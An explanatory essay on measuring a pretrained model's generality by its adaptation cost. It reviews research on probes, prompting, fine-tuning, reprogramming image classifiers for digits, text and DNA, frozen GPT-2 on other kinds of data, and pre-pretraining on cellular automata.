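# Measuring how general a pretrained model is by what it costs to adapt it

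## What it means to adapt a model, and why the cost might measure generality

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Most AI systems now in use began as a pretrained model, which is a network trained on a large body of data before anyone fits it to a particular task. People usually don't have to label this data by hand, because it already contains the right answers. For instance, a language model predicts words that have been hidden in a text, and training adjusts its parameters when the predictions are poor. Some pretrained models are trained on very mixed data, such as a large part of the public web. Others are specialist models, trained on data from one domain, such as photographs or genomes.

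Zhao and Ting (2026) explain in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that a network, while learning its training task, also builds an internal description of its input. This description makes a pretrained model useful for other work. It consists of activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A good description of a star's spectrum would let a simple calculation recover the star's temperature, which may be far from obvious in the raw measurements. Adaptation is anything people do to a pretrained model, or to its inputs and outputs, to make it perform a new task.

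### Three ways to adapt a model

A probe is a small predictor, often a weighted sum, trained on the internal activations of a frozen model (one whose parameters don't change). Suppose a grocer wants to use a network trained to name objects in photographs to tell ripe avocados from unripe ones. The grocer runs a few hundred labelled pictures through the network, records the activations near its output, and fits a weighted sum of them to the labels, so the weights of that sum are the only new parameters.

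Few-shot prompting places worked examples of a task in the model's input without changing its parameters. For example, a user can paste three customer letters into a chatbot, each labeled as a complaint or a thank-you note, and add a fourth for the model to label. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and it can work with much longer inputs. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic data and then given Wikipedia text in six real languages. With its parameters fixed, the model's prediction loss fell from eight bits per byte, the rate for blind guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of context.

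Fine-tuning is further training that changes some or all of a model's parameters. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on ten thousand discharge letters, each paired with a doctor's summary, so that it summarises letters in the house style. Variants that need less compute freeze most of the network and train only a small part of it, or a small addition. According to Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, such methods sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousand times fewer parameters. They also note that adaptation methods require different degrees of access. Prompting requires only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, whereas full fine-tuning requires access to the parameters, which a company selling a model over the internet may withhold.

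### What a model does and what people can make it do

Out-of-the-box performance is what a model does as released, with no adaptation beyond an ordinary request. It can be a poor guide to what the same model could do with a little work. In *FlowEval*, Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) argue that when a robot-control model fails at its first attempt, the failure does not show whether it needs a little extra data or a great deal. They add that a model with stronger broad abilities may not need less adaptation for a given job. To estimate in advance how much adaptation a model would need, they ran successful demonstrations of a task through the unadapted model and measured how far its predicted movements diverged from the demonstrated ones. They then fine-tuned on 17 simulated tasks with 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations each, and found that the initial divergence correlated with how success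 rates changed as the number of demonstrations increased.

The gap matters for safety testing too. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* observed that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on the day of release, because people later fine-tune the model and build software around it. The person who replied largely agreed, but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either.

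The usual definition of a foundation model concerns what people can adapt a model to do, and sets no requirement for its performance on release. Bommasani and colleagues, who coined the term, applied it to any model trained on broad data that "can be adapted", by fine-tuning for example, to many different tasks. They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it fails to convey that such models are unfinished and need adaptation. But the definition doesn't limit how much adaptation is allowed. Without a limit, it excludes very little, because people can teach a large network almost anything given enough data and training.

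### The measure in symbols

Adaptation cost supplies that price: it is what it takes to reach a stated performance on a new task. For a model M, a task T and a target performance d,

C(M, T, d) = the smallest cost(a) for which a(M) scores at least d on T,

where a ranges over the permitted ways of adapting the model and a(M) is the model after adaptation. If the grocer wants 85% of avocados sorted correctly and 40 labelled pictures are the fewest that will do, the adaptation cost is 40 examples. One can also turn the measurement round. An adaptation budget b is a fixed limit on cost, and the figure to report is then the best performance within it:

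P(M, T, b) = the highest score of a(M) on T for which cost(a) is at most b.

Both figures come from the same curve of performance against cost. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot such curves for probes and argue for fixing the target performance, because a ranking at a fixed number of examples can reverse when that number changes. In a version of their main illustration, each item is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its label depends on whether a hidden subset of the positions holds an odd or even number of ones. Model A outputs only a label, which is correct nine times in ten, and model B outputs the raw string. A probe on A reaches 90% accuracy almost at once and never improves. A probe on B does no better than chance until it has seen about 100 examples, when linear algebra identifies the hidden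 subset and accuracy jumps to 100%. A therefore ranks higher with 20 examples, and B ranks higher with 200.

Fixing the target helps by making the standard of success explicit, but the target still has to be chosen. A needs less data to reach 85%, yet no amount of data will bring it to 95%. A single adaptation cost means little without its target, so it is safer to report several points on the curve.

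Generality is then a summary over many tasks. One can count the tasks in a collection on which the model reaches the chosen target at a cost of at most b, or average its performance across the collection at budget b. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) averaged performance in this way for image models in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, mainly with 1,000 labelled examples per task. A model's latent generality is the range of tasks that people can adapt it to perform within a stated budget.

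Any such summary depends on the collection of tasks, since twenty near-copies of one task would make a model that adapts easily to it look broad. Adaptation gives a rough test of how alike two tasks are. *Transfer learning and generalization qua capability*, a LessWrong post, fine-tuned two OpenAI language models on 200 examples of one task and then on 10 of another, and compared the result with fine-tuning on the 10 alone. The eight tasks fell into three clusters: mathematics, trivia and translation. But training on addition helped with subtraction much more than the reverse, and the pattern differed between the two models, so the test does not give each pair of tasks a single similarity that holds across models.

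The smallest cost is also hard to establish, because an experiment can only show that some method reached the target at some cost, and a later method may do it for less. *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by defining adaptability for a combination of model, adaptation method and set of tasks. That is easier to measure, but it no longer describes the model alone.

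### Units that disagree

People have counted adaptation cost in at least five units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Worked cases of the new task | Training time, and examples spent on choosing a method |
| Parameters | Numbers changed or added | How long it takes to find their values |
| Bits | Information in the whole adaptation, for instance the length of a program that carries it out | The search that produced it |
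| Computation | Arithmetic operations | Human labour and the collection of data |
| Money | Everything with a price | Changes in prices, which make old figures hard to compare |

The same adaptation can be small by one measure and large by another. The model that picked up six languages from context needed no parameter changes, but it did need up to a million bytes of text. Li and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they had a language model memorise 1,000 random word pairs. Full fine-tuning generally converged after about 20,000 updates. Prompt tuning changes far fewer parameters, since it trains only the numerical codes of 100 extra tokens placed before the input, but it took more than 200,000 updates to begin performing at all well.

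No single method wins throughout, either. On new words in simple tasks, prompt tuning scored 42.6% and fine-tuning scored 46.9%. On tasks that process whole sequences of words, they scored 11.5% and 21.5%. With only 32 examples, the gap on the sequence tasks disappeared, mostly because both methods did badly.

Some of the resources used in adaptation are easy to leave out of the count. Bommasani and colleagues want evaluations to include the data people use to choose an adaptation method as well as the data they adapt with, and to record what access the method requires. If an engineer picks the best of 200 prompts by testing each on a thousand labelled cases, the adaptation has used far more than three examples, even if the winning prompt contains only three.

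### Why count the cost at all, and against what baseline

The argument for measuring cost rather than final performance is that a high score may only reflect a lot of training on the task. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) compares a model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving with one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. Ranking by final score would favour the second, but the first has arguably learned in the more desirable way.

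Their experiments include an example of this. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained one copy on several related language tasks before fitting it to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The extra training raised the final score only from 86.5 to 87.1 out of 100. They also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers when the model predicts each batch after training on the earlier ones. This total is lower for a model that learns the task quickly, and the extra training reduced it from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. A major reason is that the copy with extra training already had a trained answering layer, whereas plain BERT's total counted the first 10,000 examples as blind guesses. Even so, the copy with extra training scored 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD questions, an advantage that can't be seen from the final scores.

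However, low cost alone does not show that pretraining is responsible. The task may be easy, the network's design may suit it, or the adaptation may have been enough by itself. To test for this, researchers can use an untrained baseline, which is the same network adapted in the same way but starting from random parameters. Yogatama and colleagues trained a network of BERT's design from scratch on all of SQuAD, and it scored 14.9, against 86.5 with pretraining. On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the untrained network reached 66.3% accuracy, while guessing would give about a third. Judging by the pretrained model's score alone would therefore overstate how much pretraining helped on that task.

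The comparison also depends on the budget of labelled examples. Zhao and Ting write that a pretrained model's advantage is usually largest when labelled examples are scarce and shrinks as they become plentiful, until training from scratch catches up. The baseline is most informative when it uses the same small budget as the pretrained model.

Probes need a further check, because a powerful probe can learn a task that has nothing to do with what the model has learned. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), trained probes to name parts of speech and also to reproduce arbitrary labels attached to words. On the lowest layer of a language model, the probe was 93.7% accurate on parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on the arbitrary labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model encodes random labels better than grammar. But learning the parts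 of speech took 163 kilobits of information, while learning the arbitrary labels took 267. This is some of the better evidence that measuring cost can reveal differences that performance doesn't show.

### Where the proposal comes from and why it bears on safety

The proposal has several sources. Yogatama and colleagues defined general linguistic intelligence as the ability to adapt quickly to new tasks by reusing knowledge of a language, and researchers working on image models separately developed a similar test. Matthew Barnett's essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) put the idea in economic terms. In its hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but every later one is a thousand times cheaper with the general model. The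 example also shows that adaptation cost excludes the cost of pretraining.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of this idea in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They divide definitions of artificial general intelligence into those about what a system can learn to do and those about what it can already do. They favour learning, partly because it has an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation, whereas a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing list of benchmarks. The advantage seems smaller than they suggest, since speed also has to be measured over some list of tasks. They also object to the word "general", because they think that no system with finite resources is general, including humans, and that quick adaptation is an ability to specialise.

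The choice of word matters in practice because some people propose building or permitting only narrow systems, in the hope that these will be safer. A specialist model is trained on narrow data, but if a few dozen examples are enough to make it perform unrelated tasks, it may not be narrow in the sense these proposals need. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, suggests that developers probably cannot skip broad training for the best performance on complex tasks, but may be able to cut a finished general model down to a narrow one with fewer dangerous capabilities. How narrow that model is would depend partly on how much effort it takes to restore the removed capabilities.

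## Image classifiers made to count squares and read digits

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and networks trained on it sort pictures into 1,000 categories such as goldfish, white shark and ostrich. These networks are specialist models because they are trained only on photographs. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six of them perform new tasks without changing any of their parameters. They altered only the input picture and the meaning assigned to each output label. They called the method adversarial reprogramming because they saw it as a security problem. Someone who can only send inputs to a model might still use it for something its owner never intended. Later researchers mostly treat the method as an ordinary way to adapt a model and call it model reprogramming.

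### How the frame works

In the simplest task, a picture 36 pixels wide shows between one and ten white squares, and the network has to count them. Elsayed and colleagues placed this picture in the centre of a larger one, 299 pixels wide, and filled the space around it with a coloured pattern. They trained only this pattern and used the same one for every picture. They also reassigned the network's first ten labels, so that "tench" meant one square, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. This assignment is arbitrary and stays fixed.

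Training the frame works much like training a network. A computer runs framed pictures through the classifier, works out how each value in the frame should change to make the correct label more probable, and changes all the values slightly. In symbols, the aim is to find the numbers W that minimise

−log p(h(y) | x + P) + λ‖W‖², where P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

Here x is the small picture padded with zeros to full size, y is its correct answer, and h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for that answer. The first term is small when the classifier gives that label a high probability p. P is the frame, and the mask M is zero where the small picture is and one elsewhere. Tanh keeps every value in the range that pixels can take. The last term penalizes large values, which reduces overfitting. For handwritten digits on the Inception V3 network, the search took 60,000 steps with 400 pictures each, or 24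 million passes of a picture through the network.

A linear model can't be repurposed in this way. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it splits into two parts:

output = (weights × small picture) + (weights × frame).

In a linear model, the frame's contribution to a label's score is the same for every picture. The frame can therefore make the model favour one label throughout, but it can't change how the model weighs the pixels of the small picture inside it. Deep networks don't have this limit because their units respond nonlinearly. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so a frame that pushes the unit's input far below zero switches it off for every picture. The frame can therefore select which parts of the network respond to the small picture.

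### Scores on four tasks

Besides the counting task, Elsayed and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also tried a version of MNIST with the digits' pixels shuffled. Guessing would score about 10% on each of these three.

| Network | Counting squares (%) | MNIST (%) | Shuffled MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
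| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 |
| Inception V4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 |

The counting scores are less impressive than they look because all the squares are the same size and never overlap, so the total brightness of the picture gives the answer. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the tasks, the scores are close to those of a plain fully connected network trained directly on that dataset.

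The shuffled digits are the most informative test. Pretrained networks are usually thought to help with new tasks through feature transfer, meaning that the edges, curves and textures they have learned to detect are useful for other pictures too. Shuffling destroys a digit's edges and curves, yet four of the six networks did slightly better on shuffled digits than on intact ones. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that similarity between the old and new data does not explain their results, and that reprogramming across unrelated kinds of data is likely to work. The first conclusion seems right for digits. But the result could also mean that MNIST is easy enough to solve without any knowledge of images, since a classifier that ignores which pixels are neighbours does equally well on both versions.

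### Networks that nobody had trained

To test whether pretraining mattered, Elsayed and colleagues gave the same six designs random parameters and trained new frames for MNIST. Five scored between 10% and 45%, but ResNet V2 50 reached 93.3%, almost as high as its pretrained version. They concluded that the original task matters, but also suggested that the failures may simply be due to badly scaled random weights, which keep signals from passing through the network properly.

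Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, tested something close to this. All six networks in their own experiments contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them, using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network these records hold default values of zero and one, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić ran a single batch of 50 pictures of random pixels through each random network, let the layers record what they received, and then froze everything. This step used no real pictures and no labels. With a learned pattern, the random networks then scored between 72.0% and 91.8% on MNIST. Four of the designs also appear in the 2018 experiments:

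| Network | Pretrained, 2018 (%) | Random weights, 2018 (%) | Random weights with reset normalisation, 2022 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 72.0 |

For the 2022 figures, Englert and Lazić enlarged the digit to full size and blended it faintly into the learned pattern, which worked better than a frame, so the normalisation may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, most of the apparent advantage of pretraining in 2018 came from a weak baseline. Compared with the better untrained score for each network, pretraining adds between 2 and 23 percentage points, and less than 8 for three of the four networks.

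### Why random weights can work and training can hurt

Englert and Lazić also proved that random networks can be reprogrammed in a simplified setting. The network has two layers of random weights, and the new task has two classes. Each class has an ideal example, a long list of positive and negative values, and the two ideal examples are exact opposites. Real examples are noisy copies with some signs flipped. Adding a single pattern to every example brings the expected accuracy arbitrarily close to 100% when the number of inputs is large enough, provided that the network has no more hidden units than inputs and that some conditions on scale and noise hold.

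The proof constructs the pattern that is added to the input. For any task, some hidden units happen to push the output towards the right class and others towards the wrong one. The pattern shifts the starting level of each hidden unit, and when there are at least as many inputs as units, one can choose all these levels independently. The proof chooses them so that the helpful units stay the same and the unhelpful ones contribute less. But the construction uses the network's weights and the ideal examples themselves, so it doesn't show how many labelled examples a search for the pattern would need.

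Training can remove this flexibility. Englert and Lazić considered two-layer networks trained indefinitely on data whose classes are very cleanly separated. Every hidden unit in such a network eventually detects one class, detects the other, or does nothing. An added pattern can shift the detectors' thresholds but can't reverse what they respond to. On new tasks that point in the wrong direction, accuracy falls towards 50% whatever pattern is added. Choosing a different assignment of labels in advance only changes which tasks fail. They left it to later experiments to test whether long training has this effect in realistic networks.

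Some evidence suggests that it can. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) reprogrammed copies of AlexNet that had been trained differently. The copy trained on ImageNet reached 90.1% on MNIST. A copy trained on handwritten Chinese digits reached only 21.8%, about the same as random weights (20.5%), although its original task was far more similar to the new one. They suggest that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function, which leaves little to reuse. Their random baselines are probably too low, since their untrained EfficientNet scored 11.8% and Englert and Lazić later got 91.8% from a random EfficientNet. Poor initial scaling is less likely to explain the low score of the network trained on Chinese digits, though. For generality, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than its resemblance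 to the new task.

Researchers still disagree about what predicts success. Zheng and colleagues propose gradient alignment, which is roughly whether different pictures need the same change to the frame. Its correlation with accuracy across their 14 tasks was 0.98. Englert and Lazić object that this holds only for alignment measured after reprogramming, when one already knows whether it worked. In *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that the theory of random networks and an earlier bound are too restrictive or too rough to explain the mechanism fully. In their account, which assumes very wide networks, success depends on whether the adjustable numbers can correct the output for one example without disturbing the others, and a better source model makes this easier.

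### Counting the numbers in the frame

A picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels contains 268,203 numbers. The digit occupies 2,352 of them, which leaves 265,851 for the frame. A linear digit classifier has 7,850 parameters, with one weight for each pairing of the 784 pixels with the ten classes, plus ten constants. Trained on the same digits without a pretrained model, it usually scores about 92%.

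The frame therefore has 34 times as many adjustable numbers as a linear classifier, which already has an error rate of only about 8%. The pretrained networks beat it, with error rates of 2.5% to 5%. The random networks with reset normalisation do not, although their learned patterns contain at least 150,000 numbers. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the patterned area to 64 pixels across, which leaves about 10,000 numbers, two ImageNet networks scored only 76.5% and 70.6% on MNIST. They used only 5,000 training digits, so a linear classifier would also have scored a little below 92%, but probably not that far below.

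Elsayed and colleagues note that the frame amounts to a bias in the first layer, a constant added to the input of each unit. Williams and Ryoo (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, give theoretical and numerical evidence that networks with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function when only the biases are trained. Training every bias gives more freedom than a frame does, and such results allow the network to be as large as necessary. Still, when an adaptation has this many free numbers, success at a new task is weak evidence of latent generality, because the adaptation may have supplied the ability.

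I think the digit experiments show that pretrained image classifiers are flexible, but most of the accuracy on MNIST can be achieved without pretraining.

### Text and DNA as pictures

Harder tasks are more likely to reveal the value of pretraining. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) turned sequences into images by giving each word or DNA letter its own learned square patch and laying the patches out in order. They fed these images to four frozen ImageNet networks and assigned ten ImageNet labels to each new class.

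The text results were good but hard to interpret. A pretrained ResNet-50 sorted encyclopedia abstracts into 14 topics with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 30.1% with random weights. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 97.1%. On film reviews, the highest accuracy came from an untrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Every word in the vocabulary has a patch with at least 768 learned numbers. Those numbers can encode whether the word is favourable, so the network may only have to add up these ratings across the review.

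DNA is a better test, because it has only four letters and their order matters. One task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. The training set had 2,700 sequences of 60 letters each. Counting single letters gave 51.4% accuracy, and counting short runs of letters gave 72.2%. The pretrained vision transformer scored 95.3%, clearly above its untrained version and slightly above the best network that Neekhara and colleagues trained from scratch, which scored 93.3%. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.6% to 94.5%, but Inception V3 reached 91.2% with random weights and 95.1% with pretraining. On a second DNA task, about the proteins that DNA wraps around, the best reprogrammed network scored 82.6%, while a network trained from scratch scored 86.8%.

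In these cases, a photograph classifier really was useful for work on genes. How much training on photographs helped depends heavily on the network, and without reset normalisation, some of the random baselines may again be too weak.

### Scarce medical data

Reprogramming looks most useful where labelled data are expensive. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) reprogrammed ImageNet networks for three medical tasks, assigning several ImageNet labels to each diagnosis. The table shows their results for ResNet-50.

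| Task | Trained from scratch (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Reprogrammed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autism, from brain scans | 51.6 | 52.9 | 73.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease, from retina images | 73.4 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Types of skin lesion | 72.1 | 76.9 | 82.1 |

The autism data came from 1,034 people, about half of them with a diagnosis. Reprogramming also beat the best earlier method that Tsai and colleagues ran, which scored 69.4%. Fine-tuning plausibly did worse because adjusting millions of parameters on so few examples leads to overfitting. But the fine-tuning baseline followed a standard software tutorial and did little better than guessing, so a more careful version might close some of the gap. Tsai and colleagues also didn't try reprogramming random networks, which would have shown how much training on photographs helped.

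A version of the method that needs only a model's outputs lost between 0.3 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on ResNet-50. When applied to a commercial image-moderation service, it classified the autism data with 67.3% accuracy after about 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04. The adaptation is cheap in money, even though the frame contains more than 100,000 numbers.

### Doing more with a smaller adaptation

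By 2025 reprogramming had become a routine technique. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025), for instance, describes how to train several input patterns with different roles for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. More recent work raises the question of whether the frame is needed.

In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the input frame untrained and fitted a linear formula to all 1,000 output scores of a frozen ImageNet network, using a single pass through the training data. This is essentially a probe on the outputs. It averaged 68.6% accuracy across 12 image tasks with the small network ResNet-18. The strongest earlier method of assigning labels without gradient training averaged 46.7%, even with 200 passes of frame training, and a linear formula trained together with the frame averaged 56.3%. Adding 20 passes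 of frame training to the new method raised its average only to 69.3%.

On CIFAR-10, the formula scored 86.2% with about 10,000 parameters, while the 2018 frames, with about 265,000, scored at most 69.1% on larger networks. This illustrates why a measured adaptation cost is only an upper bound. Much of the information was already in the outputs, but the fixed assignment of ten labels discarded it. The exception was SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, on which the formula scored 72.3% and the version trained with a frame scored 82.1%. For some tasks, then, changing the input does add information that the ordinary outputs lack.

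The clearest case for pretraining comes from a very small adaptation. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) separate two things the adapter has to learn: which of the old labels the altered inputs should produce, and what those labels should mean. The number of examples needed grows with how much there is to learn in the two parts combined, and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. In one experiment, they adapted networks trained on upright digits to classify digits lying on their side as odd or even. The adapter could choose one of four rotations and mark each of the ten old labels as odd or even. That gives 4,096 possible adaptations, so choosing one takes only 12 bits.

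With 50 labelled examples, the two pretrained networks misclassified 1.0% and 0.6% of new digits. With the same choices and 3,200 examples, untrained networks were wrong 43.6% and 50.8% of the time, and guessing would be wrong about half the time. An adaptation this small can't solve the task by itself, so nearly all of the performance must come from the pretrained model. But the new task was very close to the old one, and nobody has shown that 12 bits would make a photograph classifier read digits.

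## A language model reused on images and proteins

The reprogramming experiments made photograph classifiers sort text and DNA. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) instead started with a language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They trained about a thousandth of its parameters on problems about bits, arithmetic, images and proteins, and reported that it did about as well as networks trained entirely on each task. Within months, another group showed that this claim depended on one setting of the training procedure, although part of the result held up.

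### GPT-2 with almost everything frozen

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that handles its input as a list of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Attention layers let each token collect information from earlier tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Lu and colleagues froze both kinds of layer, which hold nearly all of the parameters, and trained only four small parts:

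- a new input layer, which turns a piece of the new data, such as a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, into the 768 numbers that GPT-2 uses for a token
- the position embeddings, which mark each token's place in the list
- the scale and shift of each normalisation layer
- a new output layer, which is a weighted sum of the last token's activations

For small photographs, these parts contain about 107,000 of the model's 124 million parameters, or 0.086%. The input layer processes one token at a time and the output layer uses only the last one, so only the frozen attention layers combine information from different parts of a picture or a protein.

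The experiments covered seven tasks. In bit memory, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore it. In bit XOR, it marks the positions where two short strings differ. In ListOps, it evaluates nested expressions, such as max(4, 3, min(2, 3)), whose value is a single digit. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the digits and small photographs from the reprogramming experiments, and a harder version of CIFAR-10 supplies each picture one grey pixel at a time. The last task is to sort proteins into 1,195 types of fold.

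Lu and colleagues adapted three other frozen networks in the same way: an untrained baseline, a network trained only on bit memory, and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. The last row of the table gives results for transformers trained in full on each task, without pretraining.

| Network | Bit memory (%) | Bit XOR (%) | ListOps (%) | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 by pixel (%) | Protein folds (%) |
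| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, language | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Frozen, random | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Frozen, bit memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Frozen, photographs | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| Trained in full | 100 | 100 | 38 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 42 | 9 |

The untrained baseline reaches most of the pretrained model's accuracy on most tasks. Language pretraining adds 24 percentage points on bit memory, nothing on bit XOR, and between 2.5 and 6.5 points elsewhere. Pretraining on photographs works better than pretraining on language for both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect, but worse for proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. The evidence for this is weak, since an older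 kind of network, trained in full on the proteins, scored 12%.

Some of the benefit comes from the magnitude of GPT-2's parameters rather than from anything specific it learned. Lu and colleagues drew random parameters with the same mean and spread as GPT-2's in each layer. These parameters recovered all of the advantage on bit memory and most of it on ListOps and MNIST, much as resetting the normalisation rescued random image classifiers. On both versions of CIFAR-10, however, they did worse than ordinary random parameters.

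The networks can also differ in training speed, which final accuracy doesn't measure. The pretrained and random networks both solved bit XOR perfectly, but the pretrained one took about a fortieth as many training steps. It was no faster on CIFAR-10 or proteins.

### A change of learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training is slow if the rate is too low and can break down if it is too high. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task except proteins. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used separate validation data to choose the best rate, and averaged three runs. They also repaired ListOps. The original software had cut off long expressions and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long expressions impossible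 to solve.

| Network | ListOps (%) | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 by pixel (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Unfrozen, random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Unfrozen, pretrained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Later results contradicted the claim that a frozen language model matches full training. On three of the four tasks, the frozen model scores 7 to 12 points below a network of the same design trained from scratch. Lu and colleagues had used a learning rate just below the point where training an unfrozen network collapses. When they fine-tuned all of GPT-2 at that rate, it reached only 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on the pixel-by-pixel version. Rothermel and colleagues got 77.7% and 67.8% from the same model.

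Pretraining on language still helps in the reply's experiments. Among frozen networks, the pretrained one does best on all four tasks. Among unfrozen networks, pretraining adds 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 by pixel and 0.3 on MNIST, and makes little or no difference on the other two. In the later version of their paper, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2022), Lu and colleagues still write that language pretraining "can improve performance and compute efficiency" on other kinds of data, and the reply's results largely support this. Rothermel and colleagues didn't repeat the protein task, so the only evidence for that result is the original experiment.

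### How hard the experimenter tried

A measured adaptation cost is only an upper bound, as the reprogramming experiments showed, and comparisons become less reliable when some measurements are too high by a larger proportion than others. Here the single learning rate suited the frozen networks fairly well and the unfrozen ones very badly, which reversed the ranking. On ListOps, Rothermel and colleagues found a different ordering of the four networks at each learning rate they tested between 0.00001 and 0.001.

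Tuning also changed how much pretraining seemed to contribute. The gap between the frozen pretrained network and the untrained baseline shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST, but grew from 2.5 to 10.5 on CIFAR-10 by pixel. A poorly tuned comparison can therefore understate or exaggerate latent generality. The obvious remedy is to tune every model with the same effort, and to count it as part of the effort of adapting the model, like the search for a good prompt.

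Here too, the measured amount of adaptation depends on the unit. Freezing GPT-2 reduces the number of changed parameters by a factor of about a thousand, but it makes training longer. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model needed 380,000 steps to reach its best score, and the unfrozen one passed that score after 43,000.

### From cellular automata to language

Other researchers have tried the reverse, starting with data that contain no language. They first train a network briefly on sequences produced by simple rules, then train all its weights on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Many of them call the first phase pre-pretraining. The second phase takes far more training than a light adaptation would. The experiments measure how much the first phase reduces the ordinary data the network needs.

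In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of grids, each with 12 by 12 cells in ten colours. All the cells update at once at each step, and each cell's next colour depends on its neighbours. The update rule is a tiny neural network with random parameters, and every sequence has a new one. To predict how the grid will change, the model must infer the rule from the earlier steps. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because the patterns were too simple.

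After 164 million tokens of this data, they replaced the input and output layers and began normal training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. A perplexity of 14 means the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, training on the automata first reduced perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82 on web text, from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematics and from 1.92 to 1.84 on code. Across their experiments, models trained this way reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. A first phase on the same number of tokens of ordinary text did not improve perplexity on web text.

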